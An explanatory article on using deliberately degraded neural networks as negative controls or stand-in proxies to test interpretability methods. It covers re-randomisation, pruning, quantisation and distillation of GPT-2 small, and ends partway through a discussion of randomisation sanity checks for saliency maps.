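# Degraded models in interpretability: negative controls and stand-in proxies

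## What a degraded model is and the two ways it is used

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Their methods produce claims about the inside of the network, for instance that one component tracks the subject of a sentence. These claims are hard to check because the network's calculation came from training, and nobody has a written account of it to compare them with. Some researchers therefore deliberately damage a copy of the network and run the same method on it.

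A *degraded model* here is a network that performs its task worse because someone has altered it. The *intact model* is the trained network that the researcher wants to understand, and the *target mechanism* is the internal computation that the researcher claims to have found there using some method. A degraded model can serve as a *negative control*, where the researcher assumes the target mechanism is missing from it, so a valid method should find less structure in it than in the intact model. It can also serve as a *stand-in proxy*, where the researcher assumes it has kept the target mechanism and studies it in place of the intact model.

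### Weights, activations, layers and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with the input.

Much of the work on degraded models concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain the steps for people outside the field. The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A table of weights, the *embedding*, turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019). A stack of *layers* then refines the vector. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information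 from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a bank of simple units called neurons that works on each position by itself. Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector they received:

new state = old state + output of the heads + output of the MLP

This running sum is the *residual stream*. Because each layer adds to the sum, even a layer with random weights passes on its input, with something random added. An *unembedding* table converts the last state into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits are then converted into probabilities.

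*Loss* measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a language model, it is the average of −log *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. Many studies instead report *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the loss. Lower is better for both. Training moves the weights towards lower loss and leaves them near a low point. Vaintrob observed in the essay *Dmitry's Koan* (2025) that most changes to the weights, random or deliberate, then make the loss worse. Networks are therefore easy to degrade, and researchers have many ways of doing it.

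### What interpretability methods report

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Interpretability methods give quite different kinds of explanation for how it does this.

An *attribution map* scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. A common score is how fast the output changes as each input value changes. For a photograph, the result is a heat map over the pixels, and for the sentence about Mary, it is one number per token.

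A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from a network's activations. For example, one could train a probe to tell from the last token's activations which of the two names occurred twice. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point, though the network may not use it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a few active items, called *latents*, from a large learned dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has numbers, and lets only 32 latents be active at once. To interpret a latent, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and describes what they share.

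A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. The sentence about Mary comes from the best-known example. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification, often shortened to IOI, and scored it by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The circuit they proposed has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its main parts follow a procedure that a person could write down:

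1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers do little until a researcher disables the regular name movers, then take over. To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside it with averages from similar sentences with three unrelated names, and measured how well the circuit still did the task.

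*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher runs the network on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a similar prompt and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. In the running example, the second prompt might replace the second "John" with "Alice", so that no name repeats and neither "Mary" nor "John" is the obvious answer. If copying one head's activation from the original sentence into the altered one makes "Mary" the answer again, that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree because a head may be sufficient but unnecessary if the network has a working backup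 for it.

### Ways to degrade a network

Vaintrob describes degradation as a dial that runs from 0, a network with random weights, to 1, the intact model. Every setting in between is a degraded version of the intact model. The dial is useful, but it only shows how much a method removes, and the methods below also differ in what they remove.

*Re-randomisation* replaces trained weights with random draws. In their fullest version, Heap and colleagues redrew every weight matrix, including the embeddings, from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This removes everything that depended on the particular arrangement of the weights, but keeps the architecture and the typical size of the weights in each matrix. Some information about the input also survives, because each token still has its own vector, though a meaningless one, and the residual stream carries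 it forward.

A second version keeps the trained embedding and unembedding tables and re-randomises the rest. The heads and MLPs lose what they learned, so the circuit for the Mary sentence should be gone. The tables still hold everything they encoded, including learned resemblances between words, such as between first names.

Researchers can also use the *weights at initialisation*, the random values from which training started. These are available for Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published snapshots from the whole course of training. A network with these weights has not learned anything, so it lacks the target mechanism as surely as a fully re-randomised one does, but its weights differ in scale from the trained weights. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on each kind of network and scored them on standard measures. The scores for the re-randomised networks were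 closer to those for the trained network than the scores for the network at initialisation were, and the researchers suspect that this difference in scale is the reason.

Researchers often call such networks *null models*. A null model has the architecture or statistics of the intact model but lacks the learned computation that the researcher is testing for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, lists some milder ones, such as re-initialising a single block of the network or applying a random rotation to a representation. Researchers can also leave the network intact and damage the tool. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes controls of this kind, which keep the trained transformer and freeze or constrain part of the SAE, from an SAE trained on a random transformer, which removes the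 transformer's training but keeps the dictionary-learning procedure.

*Added noise* disturbs the trained weights, or the activations during a run, without replacing them. A little noise leaves most of the computation recognisable, while a lot comes close to re-randomising the model. The effect also depends on where the noise is added. In one comparison condition, Heap and colleagues kept all the trained weights but fed in a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, so "John" had a different vector on its second appearance. The heads that detect repetition would still be intact, but their input would no longer contain the repetition they detect.

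Vaintrob prefers a more selective kind of noise, Langevin sampling, which alternates steps that lower the loss with random steps to find weights near the trained ones that have a chosen, somewhat higher loss. Vaintrob expects this to disrupt computations that use a lot of the network's capacity but reduce the loss only slightly, such as those that memorise single training examples, and to preserve those that are useful for many inputs.

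An *earlier training checkpoint* is a snapshot of the same network from partway through training. It lacks whatever the network learned afterwards, but it contains real learned computation with no artificial damage. Vaintrob doubts that checkpoints are a good choice for keeping only the most general mechanisms, because networks often learn narrow behaviours before general ones.

The remaining methods come from engineering, where people use them to shrink models or reduce the compute they need. *Pruning* sets some of the weights to zero. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, separate unstructured pruning, which removes single weights, from structured pruning, which removes whole heads or neurons. Researchers can choose what to remove at random or by a criterion, most often size, on the theory that small weights matter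 least. In their study, Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the heads or of the neurons and did no retraining, so the remaining weights kept their trained values. Those weights may receive quite different inputs, however, because the parts they depended on can be gone.

*Quantisation* keeps every weight and lowers its precision. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used the simplest scheme, rounding to the nearest point on a grid. For *b* bits and a group of weights *w*, the rounded weight is

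ŵ = *s* · round(*w*/*s*), with *s* = max|*w*| / (2^(*b*−1) − 1)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and *b* is 4, then *s* is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a grid step, so the damage is small for each weight and spread over all of them. At 7 or 8 bits the damage can be so slight that the model is hardly degraded, and one 7-bit copy in Duan's experiments had a better perplexity than the original.

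*Distillation* trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. The student has its own weights and is trained to match the teacher's outputs, so it need not compute them the same way. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT-2, which has twelve layers, with its student DistilGPT-2, which has six. DistilGPT-2's developers initialized it from every other layer of GPT-2 and then trained it further. In GPT-2, 19 of the 26 heads in the circuit for the Mary sentence are in layers 6 to 11 (counting from 0), but DistilGPT-2's layers are numbered only 0 to 5.

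A researcher who studies such a student needs a *correspondence*, a stated match between parts of the stand-in and parts of the intact model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tried matching layers by number and by relative depth. The student's last layer is matched with layer 5 of GPT-2 under the first rule and with layer 11 under the second. Pruning and quantisation avoid this problem at the level of heads, because head 9 of layer 9 stays in the same position, although its function may change.

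### The same method as control and as proxy

Suppose that a new method takes in GPT-2 small and a set of sentences like the one about Mary, and returns a circuit.

To use a negative control, the researcher re-randomises a copy of GPT-2 small and runs the method on it with the same sentences and settings. The copy has no learned procedure for picking the right name, so a valid method should find no circuit, or one that accounts for much less of the model's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this comparison as a hypothesis test, with randomised computation as the null hypothesis. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis returned regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.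 Since the salmon was dead, the fault had to lie in the analysis, which had made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

To use a stand-in proxy, the researcher prunes a copy of GPT-2 small and expects the method to find the same circuit in it, with duplicate token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers in their old places. A reduced network is useful because it has fewer other things going on. Vaintrob argues in a follow-up post, *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, that an apparent circuit in a large network may be an accidental patchwork of pieces from other circuits. On this view, a good degradation keeps a subset of the original circuits and adds few new ones. If the effect still appears after much of the rest has gone, and the experiment's own interference no longer reduces the network's performance much, the effect is less likely to be an accident.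 Whether a mechanism survives compression also matters in practice because, as Duan notes, people interpret full-precision models and then deploy quantised ones.

A method can find the same list of heads in both experiments. In the re-randomised copy the list counts against the method, because a negative control must lack the target mechanism, but in the pruned copy it counts in the method's favour, because a stand-in proxy must retain the mechanism. How badly a copy performs does not show whether the mechanism is present. Faumi and Sumanathilaka produced a pruned GPT-2 that still had all 26 heads of the circuit but scored the wrong name above the right one in most sentences. With a heavily pruned network or an early checkpoint, the researcher may not know beforehand whether the mechanism is there, and the obvious way to find out is to use the kind of method that the experiment was supposed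 to test.

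## What each use assumes and what each result can mean

A degraded model can test a method only if the researcher knows something about the model independently of the method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a university textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes how researchers who have no true explanation for comparison state conditions that every sound method must meet and then check those conditions. The conditions for negative controls and stand-in proxies hold only under assumptions about how the damage changed the network.

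### What a negative control assumes

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem because they usually cannot run experiments to study the causes of disease. Suppose vaccinated pensioners die less often in winter than unvaccinated ones. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. An epidemiologist can repeat the analysis with an outcome the vaccine cannot affect, such as broken bones. If vaccinated people also break fewer bones, the analysis is picking up their better health.

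Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, took this idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate their definition as two conditions. The control must have no causal link to the thing under study, and it must share the *bias structure* of the original comparison, meaning the same sources of error act on both. Broken bones are a good control if frailty makes them more likely, as it does death. Hay fever would be a bad control because vaccinated and unvaccinated people might have equal amounts of it even if their general health differed, so the epidemiologist would learn nothing about the original analysis.

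For degraded models, the two conditions become the first two of these assumptions, and the third is that the method works at all:

1. The target mechanism is gone.
2. Whatever else could lead the method to report the mechanism is still there, including the statistics of the inputs, the architecture and the scale of the activations.
3. The method can detect the mechanism where it exists.

Full re-randomisation removes the target mechanism by construction, but partial damage may not. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine the common practice of randomising an image classifier from the output layer downwards. They write the network as *g*(*φ*(*x*)), where *φ* is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and *g* is the upper part, which the researcher randomises. If *φ* does not respond to a pixel, then *g*(*φ*(*x*))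 cannot respond to it either, whatever *g* is. A faithful attribution map must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after the randomisation, so the two maps should stay partly alike.

Redundancy is another reason why a mechanism may survive the damage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses *overdetermination* to describe networks where several mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour on their own. If a researcher re-initialises one layer of GPT-2 small that contains name mover heads, the backup name movers in other layers may still copy "Mary" to the output, and a method that then reports a circuit for the task may well be right.

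The second assumption fails when the control differs from the intact model in too many ways. For example, a flawed method might return every attention head whose output exceeds a fixed size. The weights of a network at initialisation differ in scale from trained ones, so all the outputs might fall below that size. The method would then return nothing and pass the test. A re-randomised network with weights of the trained scale would reveal the fault.

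It is hard to satisfy both assumptions at once, because more thorough damage makes it surer that the mechanism is gone but also makes the network less like the intact model in other respects. This is a good reason to use several controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing among null models by the question each one helps answer, such as whether the trained embeddings already contain the information that a method finds deeper in the network. For cases where controls disagree, the epidemiologists Bots and colleagues mention the suggestion that researchers rank their controls beforehand by how likely each is to meet the assumptions, so that they do not pick the most convenient one afterwards.

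Nobody can fully verify that a control shares the bias structure of the original comparison. Bots and colleagues call this assumption untestable in epidemiology, and they cite a review in which only 4.3 per cent of 184 papers with negative controls gave reasons for it. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can feed both networks the same inputs and measure the scale of the activations in each, but they still cannot list everything that might mislead a method.

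The third assumption matters when the method finds nothing in the control. An empty result may mean that the method does not invent mechanisms, or that it was too weak to report anything. Bots and colleagues note that a biased analysis can produce a null result if there is too little data or if two biases cancel out. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that a small bias in the control comparison can accompany a large one in the comparison of interest. The same could happen with networks, because activations are far more patterned in a trained network than in a random one. A method could return almost nothing on the random network and still mistake some of the trained network's patterns for a mechanism.

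Checking that a method can detect anything requires a *positive control*, a case in which the mechanism is known to be present. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter in a handbook on health data, describes both negative and positive controls as research questions whose answer is already known. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an example from image classification, in which researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a class name written in the corner, and varied the probability *p* that the caption was wrong. When *p* = 0, the caption is such an easy clue that the network almost certainly relies on it, so an attribution map should highlight it. When the captions are very noisy, the map should not highlight them. The researchers knew this without an attribution method because they had built the clue into the training data.

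### What a stand-in proxy assumes

Using a degraded network as a proxy for the intact one assumes that the target mechanism has survived. Whether it has can depend on how the researcher describes the mechanism. When backup name movers replace the regular ones, the procedure stays the same, but different heads carry it out. The damaged network is then an acceptable proxy for testing a claim about the procedure, but not a claim about the original name movers. The researcher should decide which claim to test before running the method, because either description, chosen afterward, can make a disappointing result look like a success.

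The proxy also needs a correspondence with the intact model. Matching layers by number or by depth, as one has to with a distilled student, is the visible part of the problem. A less visible part concerns the intact model by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation *e* as a simplified model that has to answer questions *q* about the network, such as what the output would be if one activation had another value. The error of the explanation is its average error over those questions:

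*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives to *q*)

Here *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is *identifiable* if exactly one candidate has the lowest *L*. The paper argues that the most common interpretability tasks do not meet this condition, and that quite different circuits can tie for the lowest *L*.

Ties between explanations make proxy results hard to interpret. Suppose circuits A and B explain GPT-2 small equally well. A method might return A for the intact model and B for a lightly pruned copy, and the researcher would conclude that pruning had destroyed the mechanism, when only the method's tie-breaking had changed. The method could also return A both times because it always breaks ties the same way, and the researcher would mistake this consistency for evidence that A is the true circuit. *The Dead Salmons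 of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of tied explanations. Comparing the intact model's set with the proxy's would be fairer than comparing two single circuits.

The last assumption is that the damage has not given the network a new way to produce the same behaviour. This assumption is least safe for distillation. Pruning without retraining cannot teach the network anything new, but it can activate a dormant mechanism, which researchers call the *hydra effect*.

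Damaging a network without retraining it also has a drawback. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that when someone deletes a neuron from a trained network, the rest of the network learned its weights with that neuron present. The experiment therefore shows how the loss affects this network, but not whether a network could have done without such a neuron. In earlier work, they tested that by training networks with a penalty on neurons that respond to particular classes of image, and found that the networks hardly needed them. Similarly, a pruned proxy may fail at a task even if every head in the circuit is intact, because those heads learned their weights with the pruned parts present. Retraining would repair this, but it would also give the network a chance to learn a different solution.

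### One result, several explanations

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the mechanism is present. Its equation and numbers are illustrative and do not come from the literature.

Suppose that a researcher makes 100 copies of GPT-2 small, deletes a different random set of heads from each, and runs a circuit-finding method on all of them. Some copies still contain the circuit for the Mary sentence and others do not. Let *r* be the share of copies that keep the mechanism. Let *h* be the rate at which the method reports the mechanism in copies that have it, and *f* the rate at which it reports the mechanism in copies that lack it. The overall share of copies in which the method reports the mechanism is then

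*R* = *r* · *h* + (1 − *r*) · *f*

A good method has *h* close to 1 and *f* close to 0. Most methods return a degree of fit rather than a yes or no, so the researcher also has to decide what counts as a report. Bots and colleagues advise epidemiologists to define a null result before they see the data. The same advice applies here, because a researcher who has seen the data can usually find a cut-off that gives the preferred answer.

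If the method reports the circuit in half of the copies, *R* = 0.5. A researcher using the copies as negative controls wants to know *f*. If a positive control has shown that *h* is 0.9, then *f* = (0.5 − 0.9*r*) / (1 − *r*), which depends on *r*. A researcher using them as proxies wants to know *h*. If tests on fully re-randomised networks have shown that *f* is 0.1, then *h* = (0.5 − 0.1(1 − *r*)) / *r*, which also depends on *r*.

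| Use of the copies | Known rate | Share that keep the mechanism | Rate that follows from *R* = 0.5 | Verdict on the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control | *h* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.1 | *f* ≈ 0.46 | Poor: many false reports |
| Negative control | *h* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.10 | Good |
| Stand-in proxy | *f* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.90 | Good |
| Stand-in proxy | *f* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.9 | *h* ≈ 0.54 | Poor: misses almost half |

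When *r* = 0.5, both calculations arrive at the same method. It reports the circuit in 45 of the 50 copies that keep it and in 5 of the 50 that lack it. That makes 50 reports in total, and the method is right about 90 of the 100 copies. A researcher who treated all 100 copies as negative controls would assume *r* = 0 and wrongly conclude that the method reports the circuit in half of the copies that lack it. One who treated them all as proxies would assume *r* = 1 and wrongly conclude that it misses the circuit in half of the copies that keep it.

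By the equation, reading *R* as *f* overstates the rate of false reports by *r*(*h* − *f*), and reading it as *h* understates the rate of detection by (1 − *r*)(*h* − *f*). Both errors are largest for good methods, because *h* − *f* is largest for them.

Observing *R* narrows the possibilities a little. If *h* is 0.9, *r* can be at most 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, because otherwise correct reports alone would exceed half. But *f* could still be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the researcher needs evidence about *r* from another source.

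Sometimes the evidence comes from how the researcher made the network. Re-randomising every weight puts *r* at practically zero. A researcher can also train a network so that it has to use a certain clue, as with the captioned cabs, and check that it still depends on the clue after the damage. For pruned networks, task performance is a poor guide, and the best evidence often comes from a second method with different weaknesses. For example, a researcher could use activation patching to check whether the name movers still copy names before testing an attribution method on the network.

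A single degraded network either has the mechanism or lacks it, so *r* is the researcher's probability that the mechanism is present. Because researchers can differ on this probability, one can use an early training checkpoint as a control while another uses the same checkpoint as a proxy.

The equation treats *h* and *f* as fixed, but a mechanism may well be harder to detect when more damage surrounds it. If so, a positive control on an undamaged network gives too high a value for *h*.

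### Methods that pass a test without working

A method that ignores the network and always returns the same 26 heads would get a perfect score on every proxy test, because its result for the proxy would match its result for the intact model. In the equation, *h* and *f* are both 1, so *R* is 1 whatever *r* is. An edge detector is a similar case in image classification. It traces the outlines in a photograph without using any network, and its output can look like a plausible attribution map. Leavitt and Morcos use this example to argue that researchers must be able to tell whether a result comes from the method or from the system under study.

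A negative control exposes the constant method immediately, because the method returns the same 26 heads for a network with random weights. But a method that draws 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random each time easily passes a test of whether its answer changes when the researcher randomises the weights. Two such draws share 26 × 26 / 144 heads on average, or fewer than five, so the answer would have changed even if the weights had not. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for attribution maps, where random noise scores very well on a common measure of change. A method that never reports anything does even better on controls, because with *h* = *f* = 0 it cannot make a false report.

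A proxy would expose both of these methods, because random draws do not match from one network to the next and a method that reports nothing recovers nothing. The two tests therefore need each other. If a researcher has a group of controls and a group of proxies, and knows *r* for each, subtracting one report rate from the other gives

*R*(proxies) − *R*(controls) = (*r*(proxies) − *r*(controls)) · (*h* − *f*)

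Suppose that a tenth of the controls and nine tenths of the proxies keep the mechanism. A method with *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 reports it in 18 per cent of the controls and 82 per cent of the proxies. Dividing the difference in reporting rates, 0.64, by the difference in *r*, 0.8, gives *h* − *f* = 0.8. The difference in reporting rates is zero for the constant method, the silent one, and any other method whose reports do not depend on whether the mechanism is there. The calculation assumes that *h* and *f* are the same in both groups, which is doubtful if the controls are much more heavily damaged than the proxies.

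### Readings and misreadings

The table below is also an original synthesis. It shows what each result supports if the assumptions hold, and how people tend to overinterpret it.

| Use | Result | Sound reading | Usual misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control | The method reports the mechanism | The inputs, architecture or activation scale can produce such a report without the mechanism, so the same report on the intact model is weak evidence | The intact model does not have the mechanism |
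| Negative control | The method reports little or nothing | The sources of error that the control preserves do not produce the report by themselves | The method is valid, and what it found in the intact model is correct |
| Stand-in proxy | The method reports the mechanism | The finding is stable under this kind of damage, provided the method does not give the same answer for every network | The intact model works this way |
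| Stand-in proxy | The method reports little or nothing | The damage destroyed or moved the mechanism, or the method missed it | The original finding was an accident, or the method is useless |

When a method fails a negative control, the evidence for its finding weakens, but the finding may still be true. GPT-2 small would still use name movers even if the method that first pointed to them also "found" them in a random network, but the claim that it uses them would then need other evidence.

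People can also read too much into a clean control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing one a low bar, and its list of ways an explanation can go wrong shows why. A finding may be a fluke of the sample, which ordinary statistics will help detect. The researcher may have measured one thing and claimed another, for instance by showing that a probe can read a property from the activations and then writing that the network computes it. Comparison with a random network often catches this, because the probe can read the property there too. But if two incompatible circuits explain the trained network equally well, a random network can't help choose between them, because it contains neither circuit.

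What a positive proxy result can mean depends most on what the researcher predicted. Leavitt and Morcos rank hypotheses by how much they risk being proved wrong. Predicting only that some neurons will be sensitive to a feature is weak, since a few usually are. A strong hypothesis specifies an intervention, the size of its expected effect, and the result expected if a rival explanation were right. For a pruned copy of GPT-2 small, predicting that some circuit will appear is weak. A researcher makes a much stronger prediction by saying that disabling the copy's three name movers will reduce the logit difference by about as much as in the original, and by stating in advance what a smaller drop would mean.

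When the method finds nothing in a proxy, there are at least three possible explanations, and the result alone does not favour any of them. The researcher can begin by testing the method on a mechanism known to have survived in the same network. If the method finds that mechanism, it is probably not the reason for the earlier failure.

### Whether an untrained network should yield nothing

Some researchers have made it a condition of negative controls that an explanation of an untrained network must contain no information at all. Mucsányi and colleagues think this is probably far too strong. Their evidence comes from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A convolutional network with random weights, and only a linear layer trained on top, can reach 4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where guessing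 would give 0.1 per cent. The random layers evidently pass on useful information about the picture because of the way the architecture arranges them.

The objection is right about the strict condition, but the 4 per cent measures what a trained linear layer can read out of the random layers. Without that layer, the network would be guessing. A probe result showing that a random network contains information about the category is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise the category.

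More simply, an untrained network need not give an empty explanation because random weights can still make some inputs influence the output more than others. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which made randomisation tests popular for attribution maps, uses the example *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. A map based on how fast the output changes gives the scores *w*₁ and *w*₂. If the weights are random, say 0.3 and −2, the map correctly shows that the second input has more influence. A fair requirement is that the scores change when the weights do. The paper requires only that a method be sensitive to the network's parameters, and Mucsányi and colleagues propose a similar relaxed condition, that the map should change noticeably as a trained network becomes gradually more random.

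The relaxed condition does not specify how much change is enough. More change is not always better. The argument about the lower layers *φ* implies that a faithful map should keep some of its pattern when only the upper layers are random, and noise would change more than any faithful map. The definition of a negative control avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns a particular target mechanism rather than structure in general. In a fully re-randomised GPT-2 small, for example, a method may correctly report that each token's vector persists in the residual stream, but it should not report heads that detect and suppress a repeated name. To test this, a researcher can compare how much of the behaviour the proposed circuit accounts for in the trained network with how much the method's circuits account for in many random copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison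 into a Monte Carlo test.

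## Random-weight controls for attribution maps

The first long debate about random-weight controls concerned their use on attribution maps (also called saliency maps) for image classifiers. By 2018 there were many methods for making these maps, and people often judged them by how convincing the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, making the map again, and seeing whether it changed, which is easy to do with any method. Some popular methods produced almost the same map for both networks. Critics accepted the idea behind the check but disputed what its results meant, and most of their objections apply to random-weight controls in general.

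### The randomisation test

The test has two forms. In *cascading* randomisation, the researcher re-initialises the output layer, then also the layer below it, and so on down to the input, making a new map at each step until the whole network is random. In *independent* randomisation, the researcher re-initialises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. The main experiments randomised Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. Others used small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes).

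The paper compares the maps before and after randomisation using four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels by score in each map and correlates the two rankings, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
- A second version first drops the signs of the scores. A pixel that counted strongly against the class then ranks as high as one that counted strongly for it.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches.
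- The last measure correlates histograms of the directions in which each map's brightness changes (HOG).

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Under cascading randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes as the pixel changes | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's channels, each weighted by its average gradient, which gives a coarse map | Map changed |
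| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's own value | Signs scrambled, but the object stayed visible |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient along a path from a baseline image, usually black, to the real one, times the difference between the two images at that pixel | Signs scrambled, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, but with negative values set to zero at every ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs) on the way back from output to input | Map hardly changed |
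| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times Guided Backprop | Map hardly changed |

The paper counts the gradient and GradCAM as passing, and Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM as failing. But the measures did not always agree. On Inception v3, GradCAM's SSIM stayed about as high as Guided Backprop's, perhaps partly because GradCAM's maps are coarse. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that coarse maps look more alike before and after randomisation. It repeated the test on 1,000 ImageNet images and also found Guided Backprop insensitive.

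In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network has learned weights, so it resembles the intact model more closely than a random one does, but it can't have learned any real connection between images and labels. The gradient maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop's maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for its class and could easily have passed for sensible explanations.

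The paper compares the failing methods to an edge detector, which needs no network. Of all the methods, Guided Backprop and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output. A small calculation suggests why a random network can produce edges. Suppose a network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then

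gradient = sum of *a* · *w* over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel

where *w* is the filter weight that falls on the pixel and *a* is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform area the ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge some are on and others off, so the gradient there stands out even if the filter is random. The paper offers this only as a possible explanation for deeper networks.

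### Ignored signs and black pixels

For integrated gradients, the test result depended on whether the researcher kept the signs of the attributions. The correlation stayed high through much of the randomisation when the researcher ignored the signs, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when the researcher kept them.

This difference had already caused a dispute. Earlier in 2018, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, had reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones, both visually and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note defending integrated gradients, which they had helped to develop. They examined only this method and only MNIST, and attributed the result to two choices in the analysis.

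The two choices were to drop the signs of the attribution scores and to include pixels whose scores could not change. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's integrated gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero whatever the network, and nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black.

In an invented example, an image has ten pixels, eight of them black. The trained network's map gives the other two pixels scores of 1 and 2, and the random network's map gives them 2 and 1. The maps rank these two pixels in opposite order, yet their rank correlation is about 0.98 because both rank the eight black pixels lowest.

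When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. It did not fall further because both maps still contain the image as a factor. Two maps made by multiplying the same image by unrelated random numbers had an average correlation of 0.42, so for this method and measure, 0.42 means no detectable dependence on the trained weights. Without such a reference value, a similarity score from a control is hard to interpret. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

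Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy. The later paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, responded to their concerns by reporting the correlation both with and without the signs of the scores. It kept its warning about visual inspection because the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Sundararajan and Taly attributed this to how the maps are drawn. When positive and negative scores had separate colours, parts of a handwritten 8 visibly changed colour as the network became more random. They agreed that researchers still needed to study how viewers interpret such maps.

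### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two tests. The first was an occlusion test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image one by one with blurred patches and recorded how quickly the network's confidence dropped. Confidence should drop fast if the map has found the regions that matter. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit. But Guided Backprop did worse than the same three methods on the second test, cascading randomisation.

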